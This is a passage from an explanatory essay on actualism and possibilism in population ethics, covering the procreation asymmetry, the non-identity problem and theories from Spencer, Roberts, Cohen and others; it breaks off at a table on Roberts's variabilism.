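# Actualism and possibilism in population ethics, and what they imply for longtermism

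## What do actualists and possibilists in population ethics disagree about?

Actualism and possibilism are opposing views in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. Actualists hold that only the interests of actual people count morally, meaning anyone who has existed, exists now or will exist. Possibilists hold that the interests of merely possible people, who could exist but never will, also count, at least in some way. The dispute bears on the ethics of having children, on population policy and on how bad human extinction would be.

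Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child. They know that the child would have a happy life, and nobody else stands to gain or lose much either way. The couple are present people. If they will have the child, she is an actual future person even while they are deliberating, because she will exist. If they will decide against it, she is a merely possible person. Roberts (2010), in *Abortion and the Moral Significance of Merely Possible Persons*, defines merely possible persons as those who, relative to a particular world, "could but in fact never do exist". The relativity matters here because the couple's decision settles whether the child is actual or merely possible.

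Actualists count future people, provided that those people will exist. Actualism is easy to confuse with the view that only people alive today count. *How Important Is Population Ethics* (Uehiro Centre, 2014), for example, presents a choice between counting only the billions of people who exist now and also counting merely possible future people, and actualism falls between the two. *The Conception of Possible People* (Davies, 1984) points out that if a couple will have a child, the money they save now for her clothes serves her interests. If they never have a child, their saving protects nobody's interests. Likewise, in environmental policy, the people who will be living two centuries from now have a claim on us, even though none of them is alive today.

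### Quine's restriction

The American philosopher W. V. Quine stated the actualist view when he sought a principle that would favour limiting the population while still safeguarding the environment. The two aims are hard to combine. If the interests of everyone who could live in the future count, they count against smaller families, which prevent many of those people from existing. If no future person's interests count, there is little reason to look after the environment beyond our own lifetimes. Quine's solution, which Gustafsson (2024) quotes in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, was to respect the interests of people now unborn, "but only of future actual people". This gives us reason to keep the planet habitable for those who will live, without counting any interests of people who never exist against limiting the population. Gustafsson calls this the Actual-Population Restriction.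 Mary Anne Warren, Elizabeth Harman, Josh Parsons and Daniel Cohen have defended much the same view.

One motive for the restriction is moral. If the couple stay childless, nobody misses out and nobody could complain of their decision. *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People* (Arrhenius 2003) quotes Jan Narveson, who began the modern discussion in 1967, asking whose happiness has increased when a happy child is born. The child is not happier than she was before, because she didn't exist then, and she has no alter ego to be compared with.

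Quine's own motive was about what there is. "We recognize no present unactualized possibilities," he wrote. If merely possible people had interests, it would seem that there must be such people to have them, and Quine denied, on grounds independent of ethics, that there are any non-actual things. A philosopher can accept the moral motive without this one, since she might believe that there are non-actual beings but doubt that anything could matter to them.

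### Hare's duties to possible people

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare defended possibilism in several papers, including *Possible People* (1988). Caspar Hare, a different author, criticized what he calls moral actualism in *Voices from another world* (2007), a paper central to the later debate.

R. M. Hare's argument starts from his theory that when we say someone ought to do something, we prescribe it, and must be ready to prescribe the same in every relevantly similar case, whichever position we would occupy in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains how he applied this to procreation. If I am glad that I exist, then I prescribe, other things being equal, that my parents bring me into existence. I must universalise that prescription and so prescribe, other things being equal, that others relevantly like me come into existence. The couple therefore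 have some duty to have their happy child. Hare thought that the consequences for population policy were not very radical.

Hare also held that possible people can be harmed by never existing. Davies illustrates this with a couple who must choose between continuing a pregnancy that will probably produce a severely disabled child, Carol, and ending it to have a healthy child, Andrew, later. Andrew has an 80% chance of life if the couple abort and no chance if they do not. Carol has a 95% chance of life if the pregnancy continues, but little prospect of a happy one. Hare would weigh these expectations against each other and favour Andrew, who has more to lose. He wrote of the child who loses out that "surely it was a harm to him not to exist".

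Davies considers this an unnecessary "ontological extravagance". The couple can compare two situations, each containing one child, and judge each by the interests of the people who would exist in it. They can choose Andrew on that basis without supposing that a non-existent Carol suffers. The economist and philosopher John Broome has a more general objection, which Arrhenius also quotes. If never living were worse for a person than living, it would have to be worse for her if she never lived, but then there would be no one for it to be worse for.

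The universalising argument also has a weak point, which is the gladness it starts from. If I am glad that a life of this kind exists, universalising does seem to favour creating more such lives. But Hare supposed that a person is glad that *she* exists rather than somebody equally fortunate in her place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry questions whether his framework, which ignores who is who, can accommodate that attitude. An actualist can also reply more bluntly that she is glad to be alive but that her parents would have wronged nobody by remaining childless. She is treating her own case as she treats everyone else's, so universalising gives her no reason to change her mind.

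In *Inclusive Ethics* (2017), Ingmar Persson offered a newer defence of the claim that beings who never exist can be harmed. He argued that nothing is intrinsically good or bad for such a being, and that having nothing good or bad is worse for a being than having a life that is good overall. He concluded that never existing is worse for a merely possible being than having a good life. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, reply that this confuses having neutral value with having no value. An object at zero degrees has a temperature we can compare with others, but something with no temperature is neither warmer nor colder than anything. Persson's argument requires non-existence to have neutral value for the never-existing, and the fact that nothing is good or bad for them does not establish that it does.

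Bykvist and Campbell make this point with the example of Tommy, a child who lived an utterly miserable life. Persson wants to say that never existing would have been better for Tommy. Bykvist and Campbell ask whether the merely possible being that there would have been in his place is Tommy. If it is, something without a body or a location could have been a flesh-and-blood boy, which they find implausible. If it isn't, whatever is true of it doesn't show what would have been better for Tommy.

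These are serious problems for the claim that non-existence harms people, but a possibilist can do without that claim. Bykvist and Campbell suggest that we have a reason to do something whenever it would lead to somebody living a good life. The couple have this reason even if the child never exists, because it depends on what would happen if they had her. It doesn't require that there be a merely possible child. Quine's objection to unactualised possibilities therefore supports actualism in ethics less than it first appears to, and the actualist has to rely mainly on the idea that a wrong requires a victim.

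A possibilist can count merely possible people without being committed to maximizing total welfare. The online guide *Population Ethics* distinguishes several theories of how people's welfare contributes to the value of an outcome. Suppose that average welfare in the world is 50 on some scale and that the couple's child would have 40. Her life makes the outcome better on the total view but worse on the average view, because she lowers the average. Critical-level theorists count only positive welfare above a chosen baseline, so for them her life adds something if the baseline is 30 and nothing if it is 45. The total view is the usual source of the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. A possibilist may also think that the reason to have a happy child is real but weak, and that the burdens of parenthood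 easily outweigh it.

### Actualism among the person-affecting views

Actualism is a person-affecting view. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* defines these as views on which how someone's welfare matters morally depends on when she exists, or on whether she exists actually, necessarily or only possibly. The views differ on which of these distinctions matters. The last column of the table applies each view to a child whom the couple will have but could have decided not to have.

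| View | Whose welfare gets full weight | Does the couple's future child get full weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | People who exist now | No |
| Actualism | People who have existed, exist or will in fact exist | Yes |
| Necessitarianism | People who exist or will exist whatever we choose | No |
| Comparativism | People who exist in both of the outcomes under comparison | No, when the alternative is childlessness |

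Every presently existing person is a necessary person, and every necessary person is an actual one, as Arrhenius notes, but the reverse does not hold. Actualists therefore include everyone whom presentists and necessitarians include, and others too. Comparativism and necessitarianism differ once there are more than two options. Suppose the couple could remain childless, have the child and stay in the city, or have the same child and move to the country. The child's existence depends on their choice, so she is not a necessary person. But she exists in both the city and country options, so a comparativist gives her full weight in choosing between them.

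The table does not specify how to treat everyone else. Some theorists disregard them, some discount them, and others count their suffering in full but ignore their happiness. Actualists face a further difficulty because who is actual can depend on the choice being assessed. Strong and weak actualists deal with this difficulty differently.

Many people who hold person-affecting views want to preserve the *procreation asymmetry*, the claim that we ought not to create miserable people but need not create happy ones. To isolate the second part of this claim, Spencer imagines in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* that we could create a happy person, Joy, just by pressing a button. It seems permissible not to press it, even though no one would have to endure a pregnancy.

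*Comparability* is the claim that a happy life is better for a person than never existing, and a miserable life is worse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2010) observe that many problems about our duties to future generations depend on whether existence can be better or worse for someone than non-existence. Broome argues against Comparability, and Arrhenius points out that the argument works equally well against the claim about miserable lives, because if a wretched person had never existed, there would have been no "her" for that to be better for. Someone can accept both Comparability and actualism, since Comparability concerns what is good for a person and actualism concerns whose good counts.

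*Longtermism* is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Actualism threatens one prominent argument for it, which is that humanity's early extinction would prevent an enormous number of good lives.

### Two other debates with the same names

Metaphysicians use "actualism" and "possibilism" for a dispute about whether there are any non-actual things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Possibilism-Actualism Debate* introduces the dispute with the example of Pope Francis, who had no children but could have had some. What makes it true that he could have? If nobody could have had different parents, and nothing non-human could have been human, then no actual thing could have been his child. Metaphysical possibilists answer that reality also contains merely possible people, some of whom could have been his children. Metaphysical actualists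 deny that there are any such people and look for another explanation.

Quine ridiculed the possibilist answer by asking whether the possible fat man in a doorway and the possible bald man in the same doorway are one possible man or two. The usual reply is that a merely possible bald man in the doorway is not bald, a man or in the doorway, but only something that could have been all three. This reply helps the metaphysics but makes the ethics harder, because a merely possible child then has no mind or body, and it is difficult to see what could be good or bad for it. A metaphysical possibilist could well be an actualist about whose interests count. Conversely, a philosopher who believes only in actual things can accept the reason for creating happy people that Bykvist and Campbell describe.

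The deontic debate concerns whether your own future failings affect what you ought to do now. Its standard example is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith described the original case in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986) gave a well-known version. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student finds someone else, receives mediocre comments and gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never does the review, the student gets no offer. Procrastinate is able to do the review, but if she agreed, she would freely fail to do it.

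Deontic actualists conclude that Procrastinate ought to decline, because the outcome would be better if she declined than if she agreed. Deontic possibilists conclude that she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action available to her. Jackson and Pargetter took the actualist side, and the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) reproduces an obvious objection to their view along with their reply. The objection is that, on their view, she ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write the review, but she cannot do both. They replied that she ought to say no only because she would not write the review. If she did say yes and write it, that reason for saying no would not apply, and she would have done everything she ought to do.

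Everyone with a stake in Procrastinate's decision exists whatever she does, so followers of Quine and R. M. Hare can agree about whose interests count and still take either side on whether she should accept. If the couple would certainly raise their child well, what they would do is the same as what they could do, and the deontic dispute has no bearing on whether the child counts if they never have her. Gustafsson thinks deontic actualism fits the motivation for Quine's restriction better than deontic possibilism does, since deontic actualism and the restriction both concern only what is or would be actual, but he examines the restriction alongside each deontic view. Robert Pargetter took part in both debates. Two years after his paper with Frank Jackson, he and John Bigelow published a defence of a restriction much like Quine's.

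## Can actualism explain why we must not create miserable people but need not create happy ones?

Actualism seems well suited to explaining the procreation asymmetry, because if we create a miserable child, someone exists who can complain, but if we don't create a happy child, no one does. In *Axiological actualism*, Parsons (2002) developed this idea into what he called the actuality principle, which ranks states of affairs solely by how good they are for the people who actually exist. He started from metaphysical actualism, as Quine did, and concluded that the welfare a possible person would have can be a reason against creating her but never a reason for creating her.

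Suppose we create a miserable child. She is then an actual person, and things are worse for her than if we had not created her, so by the actuality principle we chose the worse outcome. If we do not create a happy child, no actual person is worse off, so the outcome we chose is no worse than the alternative.

"Never for" is slightly stronger than this reasoning supports. If we create the happy child, she is actual and things are better for her, so the principle ranks creating her above not creating her. The case against creating the miserable child has a matching gap. If we don't create the child, no actual person is better off for it, so the principle ranks the two outcomes as equal.

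### Joy and Misery

Two of Spencer's cases show what follows for right and wrong. In *Joy or Nothing*, we decide whether to create Joy, who would be happy. In *Misery or Nothing*, we decide whether to create Misery, who would be miserable. Nobody else has anything at stake in either case. Suppose Joy's life would have a welfare of +10, Misery's would have −10, and never existing counts as 0. Counting never existing as 0 assumes Comparability.

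Strong actualists say that an option is permissible if and only if no alternative is better for the people who exist given the choice we actually make. This gives the following results in Joy's case.

| What we do | Value of creating Joy | Value of not creating Joy | Permissible options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create Joy | +10 | 0 | Only creating her |
| Do not create Joy | 0 | 0 | Both |

In the bottom row Joy is not actual, so her +10 does not count. We are obligated to create Joy only if we do create her, so nobody ever violates this obligation. For Spencer, this captures the half of the asymmetry that concerns happy people, the intuition that people who don't create Joy do nothing wrong.

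One might want to add that even people who created Joy were free not to. Spencer rejects this addition because of how the choice looks in retrospect. If we have created Joy, we should be glad we did, and not creating her no longer seems an equally good option. If we haven't, there is nothing to be glad about or to regret. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) find the addition plausible in *The Parent Trap*, and many parents would probably agree, since someone can be very glad they had a child without thinking they had to.

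Misery's case goes less well.

| What we do | Value of creating Misery | Value of not creating Misery | Permissible options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create Misery | −10 | 0 | Only not creating her |
| Do not create Misery | 0 | 0 | Both |

Strong actualism implies that creating Misery is wrong if we do it but permissible if we don't. Suppose a couple decide against conceiving a child because she would be in constant pain. It is then permissible for them to conceive her, so long as they don't. Spencer calls such a permission *elusive* because it no longer holds once anyone acts on it. Under the asymmetry, the couple must not have the child, but strong actualism implies only that they need not. Elizabeth Harman objected in 2004 that creating a miserable person seems wrong whether or not anyone does it.

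Weak actualists avoid this result, and get both halves of the asymmetry, by judging each option by the interests of the people who would exist if we chose it. If we created Misery, she would exist and would be at −10 rather than 0, so creating her is wrong whatever we actually do. Not creating her is permissible because it would not be worse for anyone who would then exist. Creating Joy is permissible because it would be best for her, and not creating her is permissible because she would not exist to lose out.

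Strong and weak actualists always agree about the option we actually take, since the people who would exist if we took it are then the actual people. They disagree only about options we pass up. If we never create Misery, she is a merely possible person, so strong actualists exclude her interests, but weak actualists say those interests make creating her wrong. Campbell and Kaczmarek rightly think the name "weak actualism" is misleading, because the view explains the asymmetry by letting some merely possible people count.

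### Two equally miserable people

In a third case, *Misery or Equalmisery*, we must create one of two people, each of whom would have a life at −10. If we create Misery, she would have been better off had we created Equalmisery, because she would then never have existed. The same is true of Equalmisery if we create her instead. Strong actualism therefore implies that whichever person we create, we ought to have created the other. Weak actualism implies that both options are wrong whichever we choose, because each is worse for the person who would exist if we chose it.

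Caspar Hare objected that strong actualism puts us in the odd position of knowing, before we decide, that we ought not to do whatever we are going to do and ought to do what we won't. He described us as "weakly fated" to act wrongly. Krister Bykvist similarly argued in *Violations of Normative Invariance* (2007) that although a right action is always available to us, this is "cold comfort", because the action would no longer be right if we performed it, so nobody can comply with the theory.

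Gustafsson calls this a variance dilemma, to distinguish it from an ordinary dilemma, in which every option is wrong. Weak actualism produces an ordinary dilemma. Hare argued that it also violates plausible principles of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In this case there are only two options, so a duty not to create Misery seems to amount to a duty to create Equalmisery, but weak actualism implies that we must not create Equalmisery either.

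Some philosophers deny that ordinary dilemmas are possible, and Bykvist thinks an acceptable moral theory must rule out both kinds. Spencer is more tolerant of the ordinary kind. In the usual examples, someone must choose which of two innocent people will suffer a terrible fate, and either choice is at least better for the person she spares. Creating Misery is better for nobody and far worse for the only person it affects. If there are any real dilemmas, this is a good candidate.

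Both views are harder to defend when the second person would be even worse off. If we replace Equalmisery with Moremisery, whose life would be at −20, creating Misery seems clearly the lesser evil, but weak actualism still implies only that both options are wrong. Strong actualism implies that if we create Misery, we ought to have created Moremisery instead, which Spencer considers plainly false.

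### Can what we ought to do depend on what we do?

Strong actualism implies normative variance: which options are permissible depends on which one we choose. John Broome found it "quite implausible that what one ought to do depends on what one does", and thought this enough to cast severe doubt on actualism. Bykvist disagreed, arguing that the dependence is not paradoxical in itself. He was troubled instead by the unavoidable wrongdoing in *Misery or Equalmisery*.

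Variance makes it harder to deliberate. If I have to know whether I will create Joy before I can know whether I may leave her uncreated, the theory seems to be no help until I have already decided. Spencer concedes that when we deliberate, we cannot always identify exactly the permissible options. But he thinks it is enough that we can identify the options that would be permissible if chosen. In Joy's case both options would be, so we simply have to pick one.

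Variance may also occur outside procreation. Spencer describes someone who could adopt either of two children and would benefit the second slightly more than the first. Parents may favour their own child over a stranger's child who would gain more. If she adopts the first child, she may give him the smaller benefit because he is now hers. If she adopts the second, it seems that adopting the first instead would have been wrong. This makes Broome's complaint less persuasive as a general principle, though a critic could answer that becoming someone's parent creates a special tie that merely coming to exist does not.

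### Stable actualism

Spencer's own theory, *stable actualism*, keeps the variance in Joy's case and removes the elusive permission in Misery's. An option passes his test if it is best, or tied for best, both for the people who actually exist and for the people who would exist if we chose it. If any option passes, only those that pass are permissible.

If we don't create Misery, creating her ties with not creating her for the people who actually exist. But creating her would not be best if we did it, because she would then be at −10 when she could have been at 0. So only not creating her passes both parts of the test, and the same is true if we do create her. The results for Joy are the same as under strong actualism. If we don't create her, both options pass, and if we do, only creating her passes.

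Spencer justifies combining the two tests, which could otherwise look like an ad hoc way to get the right answers, with a principle he calls Stability. It says that whatever makes an option permissible must still be true if we choose that option. Suppose someone says that we may create Misery because nobody exists for whom that would be worse. Creating her would make this false, so it cannot make creating her permissible. The corresponding reason for not creating Joy, that nobody misses out, remains true if we don't create her. It would be false if we created her, but then we would not be relying on it.

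Spencer thinks the same principle governs belief. An honest person's evidence might suggest that she would make a good politician, but also that people who believe this about themselves usually would not. She cannot justifiably form the belief on that evidence, because forming it would undermine the support for it.

Stable actualism remains actualist about value. Spencer accepts that if we never create Misery, creating her would not have been worse than not creating her, because it would not have been worse for anyone actual. He denies only that this makes creating her permissible. This explanation of the half of the asymmetry that concerns miserable people is slightly strange, because it implies that we must not create Misery, but that if we don't, we have not avoided anything worse.

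The theory is also incomplete. In *Misery or Equalmisery* no option passes the test, so nothing follows about what we should do. Spencer considers two ways to complete it. *Hardline actualists* say that when no option passes, none is permissible. *Hierarchical actualists* say that we should then minimize "regret", the amount by which we could have done better for the people who exist given our choice. If the choice is between Misery and Moremisery, creating Misery has a regret of 10 and creating Moremisery a regret of 20, so we must create Misery. If the choice is between Misery and Equalmisery, we may create either. Hierarchical actualism gives the more natural answers here, but Spencer isn't sure that any completion of his theory is plausible.

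### When the parent has something to gain

In all of these cases, only the possible child has anything at stake. Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that when a parent's interests are also involved, strong, weak and stable actualism can require people to have children to their own detriment. In their example, Wilma has a genetic disease that would make any child of hers miserable. She would still be better off with such a child than with none, because having a child would fulfil her emotional needs. She could take a cure and have a happy child, Pebbles, but the cure would leave Wilma much worse off.

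| Wilma's options | Wilma's welfare | Pebbles's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Remain childless | 10 | Does not exist |
| Have Pebbles without the cure | 12 | −1 |
| Take the cure and have Pebbles | 2 | 10 |

If Wilma remains childless, she is the only actual person, and she would have been better off having a miserable child (12 rather than 10), so remaining childless is wrong. If she has Pebbles without the cure, both of them count, and their total of 11 is less than the 12 they would have had with the cure, so that is wrong too. Wilma can avoid wrongdoing only by taking the cure and having Pebbles, which leaves her 8 points worse off than if she had never had a child. This holds on both strong and weak actualism. On hierarchical actualism, she must take the cure and have Pebbles whatever she actually does. On hardline actualism, if she remains childless, she acts wrongly and had no permissible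 option.

This is a serious problem for theories meant to explain why nobody has to create happy people. Wilma would have no duty to have Pebbles if her only alternative were to remain childless. She acquires one because she could also have had Pebbles in a way that would be wrong. Letting Wilma give extra weight to her own welfare would not help, because Campbell and Kaczmarek imagine a case where a stranger makes the decision and Wilma only bears the burdens, and it seems no more acceptable for the stranger to have to create Pebbles.

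An actualist could defend this verdict. If Wilma remains childless, an actual person is worse off than she might have been, and the only consideration on the other side is a child who never exists. But the same reasoning counts against remaining childless even when the child would be miserable. Suppose that Wilma can only remain childless or create someone with a hellish life, and that she would gain slightly from creating him. If she remains childless, strong actualism implies that she ought to have created him, because only her interests count. Weak actualism implies that both options are wrong. Hierarchical actualism gives the right answer, since remaining childless involves far less regret, but it still requires the cure in the original case. Campbell and Kaczmarek devise two further versions of stable actualism that allow Wilma to remain childless in the original case, but both imply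 that she acts permissibly if she creates the person with the hellish life.

In *An Actualist Explanation of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Cohen (2019) accepts strong actualism as an account of what is objectively permissible, but points out that people who are still deciding don't know which world is actual. On his view, which he calls *subjective actualism*, they should therefore choose the option on which they expect actual people to fall least short of how well off they could have been. If they create Misery, they should expect an actual person to be worse off than she could have been, but they should not expect this if they don't create Joy.

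Subjective actualism may also handle Wilma's case better. Cohen notes that its verdicts match those of Michael McDermott's theory, Harm Minimization, and Campbell and Kaczmarek grant that theories of this type let Wilma remain childless. If she does, she will be 2 points below her best outcome. If she takes the cure, she will be 10 points below it, and if she has Pebbles without taking it, Pebbles will be 11 points below her own best outcome. But Cohen cannot remove the objective wrongdoing. Someone who creates Misery rather than Moremisery follows his advice correctly, yet knows that her act is objectively impermissible and that creating Moremisery would not be. Campbell and Kaczmarek still find that troubling.

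Most people may not share the intuition that all these theories are meant to preserve. Campbell and Kaczmarek cite a 2020 experiment by Dean Spears in which most participants reported intuitions contrary to the asymmetry, although Jonas Aaron has argued that the experiment did not test those intuitions properly.

### Earl's defence

Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, tries to save the asymmetry by restating it in terms of reasons. He distinguishes *requiring* reasons, which can make it wrong not to do something, from *justifying* reasons, which can make an act good or praiseworthy but cannot make it a duty. On his version, a child's prospective misery gives us a strong requiring reason not to create her, but a child's prospective happiness gives us no requiring reason to create her. Earl leaves open whether having a happy child is praiseworthy.

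The distinction makes the asymmetry more modest but doesn't explain it. Earl presents the remaining problem as a dilemma. If actualism is true, a child we have not yet created is merely possible, and her misery gives us no reason not to create her. If actualism is false, merely possible people matter, and their happiness gives us a reason to create them. Either way, half of the asymmetry fails. Earl assumes that people whose existence depends on our choices are merely possible until we create them. This is narrower than Quine's actualism, which includes everyone who will in fact exist.

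Jeff McMahan has suggested, without endorsing the idea, how a distinction of this kind could explain more. The good things in a life might cancel out the bad things in it without giving anyone a reason to create that life. If happiness gives us no reason to create people, some cancelling of this kind is necessary. Otherwise it would nearly always be wrong to have children, because every life contains some suffering. Earl considers the proposal ad hoc.

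Earl's own solution depends on the fact that creating a person takes time. He imagines Anjali, whose doctor warns her that any child she conceives in the next six months would have a miserable life. She conceives anyway, because she wants to experience discovering that she is pregnant, and ends the pregnancy in the first trimester as she had always planned. Whatever else may be wrong with this, Earl thinks, she hasn't acted against the reason not to create miserable people, because nobody was at significant risk of living a miserable life. He concludes that this reason is a reason not to *finish* creating a miserable person. The other half of the asymmetry becomes the claim that a person's prospective happiness gives us no requiring reason to *begin* creating her.

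An actualist can hold both halves of the revised asymmetry without contradiction. Earl argues that by the time we could finish creating a miserable person, there is already an actual individual to protect. A happy person whom we haven't begun to create is still merely possible. Earl calls his defence portable because he thinks people with very different philosophical commitments can accept it. But he concedes that the claim about beginning to create happy people is true only if actualism is true, and he doesn't argue for actualism, so his defence gives a possibilist no way to hold both halves.

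The revision also bears on abortion. If we have a strong reason not to finish creating a miserable person, consistency suggests we also have a strong reason to finish creating a happy one. Earl accepts this, but points out that other reasons might outweigh it and that a woman's right to control her own body might exempt her from acting on it.

Earl himself raises a more damaging case. A dying scientist has a machine that will combine a sperm and an egg and gestate the result until birth. If he switches it on, it will produce someone whose life is not worth living, and nobody will be able to intervene. Before he switches it on, he has not begun to create anyone, so the reason against finishing a miserable person doesn't apply to him. Earl replies that the case is very unrealistic and that the scientist may be acting wrongly for other reasons, such as selfishness or the addition of needless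 suffering to the universe. But apart from the machinery, this is *Misery or Nothing*. The scientist is deciding whether to create a miserable person in a single act, and strong actualists could not explain why he must not. If switching the machine on is wrong because of the suffering it would add, then that suffering counts against switching it on even if he leaves it off and nobody ever undergoes it.

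## Why might merely possible people have to count, and how can actualists reply?

If suffering that nobody ever undergoes can count against an act, then some interests of merely possible people seem to matter. Three further arguments for that conclusion concern people whose lives would be worth living. In each, actualists seem to go wrong by not counting someone.

### Healthy or Unhealthy

Suppose we are going to create one of two people. Healthy would have a wonderful life, with a welfare of 100, and Unhealthy would have a life barely worth living, with a welfare of 1. The choice affects nobody else. Many people think we ought to create Healthy, but it is hard to say whom we would wrong by creating Unhealthy. Unhealthy would have a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed. Healthy would miss out on a great deal, but she would then be merely possible, so actualists cannot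 appeal to her interests. This is the *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit made famous in 1984.

The problem also arises for social and environmental policies, which affect who meets whom and when they conceive, and so which people are born. As *Infinite utility* (2021) points out, we can assume that any two possible futures eventually have nobody in common. This is awkward for Quine, who wanted a principle that would safeguard the environment. If we use up the earth's resources, the people living two centuries from now will be poorer than the different people who would have lived then if we had conserved those resources. As long as the poorer people's lives are worth living, our extravagance will have made no actual future person worse off. Parfit responded that we should reason as if our acts did not affect who exists.

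Some actualists can do something similar. Thornley distinguishes narrow from wide person-affecting views by how they match people across outcomes. On narrow views, Healthy and Unhealthy are different people. Whichever of them we create, the other is merely possible, so narrow actualists permit either choice. On wide views, we first match each person with herself and then pair up the people left over, as far as the numbers allow. Healthy and Unhealthy then count as counterparts, as if one child could have had either 100 or 1, so wide actualists require us to create Healthy.

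Caspar Hare, whose theory Thornley classes as a wide form of actualism, offered a rationale for this. A phrase like "our child" can refer to a particular person or to whoever fits the description. If a company promises better pay for its receptionist next year, it can keep the promise even if someone else has the job by then. Likewise, a couple who postpone conception until the mother has recovered from an illness do what is better for their child, whoever that is, although no particular child is better off. If they have no child, the description fits nobody, so concern for their child in this sense gives them no reason to have one.

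The wide reply gives the verdict most people want, but it weakens the main motive for actualism. If we create Unhealthy, she has no complaint, and Healthy doesn't exist to have one. Thornley notes that wide views can require us to create Healthy even though this is not better for anyone than creating Unhealthy. Someone who accepts that can no longer argue that not creating a happy person must be permissible because it has no victim.

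Spencer instead defends the narrow verdict. In his version, we create either Joy or Lesserjoy, who would be happy, but less happy than Joy because of intermittent misery. On both strong and stable actualism, we ought to create whichever of them we do create. Spencer thinks this fits how we should feel afterwards. If we have created Lesserjoy, we should be glad we did, and it would be odd to be glad of a choice we knew beforehand was wrong. Elizabeth Harman and Kieran Setiya have argued that it can be appropriate to be glad of a choice that was wrong, and it seems possible to love a child and be glad she exists while admitting that the decision to conceive her was reckless.

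His other argument splits the decision in two. Under the procreation asymmetry, we may leave Joy uncreated, and nothing seems wrong with creating Lesserjoy when Joy isn't in question. If each of these is permissible whatever we do about the other, Spencer suggests, then we may leave Joy uncreated and create Lesserjoy. That should remain permissible if we can no longer create both people or neither, which leaves the original choice between Joy and Lesserjoy. Spencer admits that these principles can be doubted. A wide theorist will deny that the two decisions are independent, because on the wide view we may leave Joy uncreated, but not in order to create someone worse off in her place.

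Roberts (2017), in *Modal Ethics*, argues that philosophers often describe non-identity cases incompletely. She thinks that in cases where creating the worse-off child is clearly wrong, that same child could usually have been made better off, and so has a complaint. Where the child could not have been made better off, she doubts that the choice is clearly wrong. This helps narrow actualists with many realistic cases, but it will not persuade anyone who is sure that we must not create Unhealthy, because Unhealthy could not have had more than 1.

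In 2024 Thornley presented a dilemma for both narrow and wide views. Suppose we could also create both people at 10. If a narrow theorist still permits creating only Unhealthy at 1, she permits something worse for Unhealthy than creating both, even though both people would then have good lives with equal welfare. If she permits creating both, she allows us to reduce Healthy's welfare from 100 to 10 merely to add a mediocre life. If she permits only creating Healthy, then adding an option we must not take makes it wrong to create only Unhealthy, which was permissible before. Wide theorists have trouble when we decide about Unhealthy first and about Healthy later. They say it is wrong to create only Unhealthy in a single act. If it is permissible in two steps, the number of steps matters morally, which seems strange. If creating Unhealthy is already wrong at the first step, it is wrong even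 though we could still create Healthy. And if we must create Healthy because we have already created Unhealthy, then parents could be required to have another happy child because of one they had years ago.

Narrow actualists can answer their side of this fairly well. Once we can create both people, creating Unhealthy at 1 is no longer the best we could do for her, because she could have had 10. On Spencer's hierarchical actualism, if we add up people's welfare, creating only Unhealthy has a regret of 9, creating both has a regret of 80 and creating only Healthy has none, so only the last is permissible. The extra option makes a difference because it gives Unhealthy a complaint. Wide theorists can say that once Unhealthy exists, we can no longer create only Healthy, so the comparison that made our choice wrong no longer applies. But this concedes that we may do something in two steps that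 we may not do in one.

### Addition Plus

The non-identity problem suggests that actualists permit too much. Roberts's example *Addition Plus* suggests that they also forbid too much. In the version that Spencer reports from her 2010 book, there are three options:

- *Alone*: A exists with a welfare of 10, and B never exists.
- *Unequal*: A has 11 and B has 1.
- *Equal*: A and B both have 5.

Alone seems permissible, because nobody has to create B and A has a good life. But if we choose Alone, A is the only actual person, and she would have been better off in Unequal. Strong and weak actualism therefore both imply that we acted wrongly.

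A natural defence of Alone is that Unequal was unacceptable because it would have made A slightly better off only by treating B badly, giving her 1 when she could have had 5. But this defence appeals to B's interests, and B never exists if we choose Alone. Roberts thinks this refutes both strong and weak actualism.

In *Modal Ethics*, Roberts replaces A and B with groups and gives everyone 6 in Equal instead of 5. If the groups are the same size, this makes the argument slightly stronger, because Equal then has the same total as Unequal. With 5 each, Equal has a lower total (10 rather than 12), so preferring it takes some special concern for equality or for the worse off.

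Spencer replies that Addition Plus depends partly on equality, which he has set aside. He adds that if Equal is better than Unequal when both people exist, then hierarchical actualism makes Equal obligatory whichever option we choose. This avoids recommending Unequal, but it also implies that choosing Alone is wrong and that A must give up half her welfare so that B can exist. The case has the same structure as Wilma's, where actualism required her to make a great sacrifice to have a child, and the verdict is no more attractive here.

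Cohen's subjective actualism does better. If we choose Alone, we should expect an actual person to fall 1 short of what she could have had. B would fall 4 short in Unequal, and A would fall 6 short in Equal, so on this view we should choose Alone. But Cohen still has to say that choosing Alone is objectively wrong.

### Counting losses instead of people

Roberts's own theory, *variabilism*, is meant as a middle way between excluding merely possible people and including them fully. In her 2010 book, she says that a person incurs a loss whenever we could have given her more welfare than we do. The loss counts morally if the person exists, or will exist, in the outcome where she incurs it, but not if she never exists in that outcome. The same rule applies to everybody, so we don't have to divide people into those who matter and those who don't.

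| Option | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 | 5, but it does not count |
| Unequal | 0 | 4 |
| Equal | 6 | 0 |

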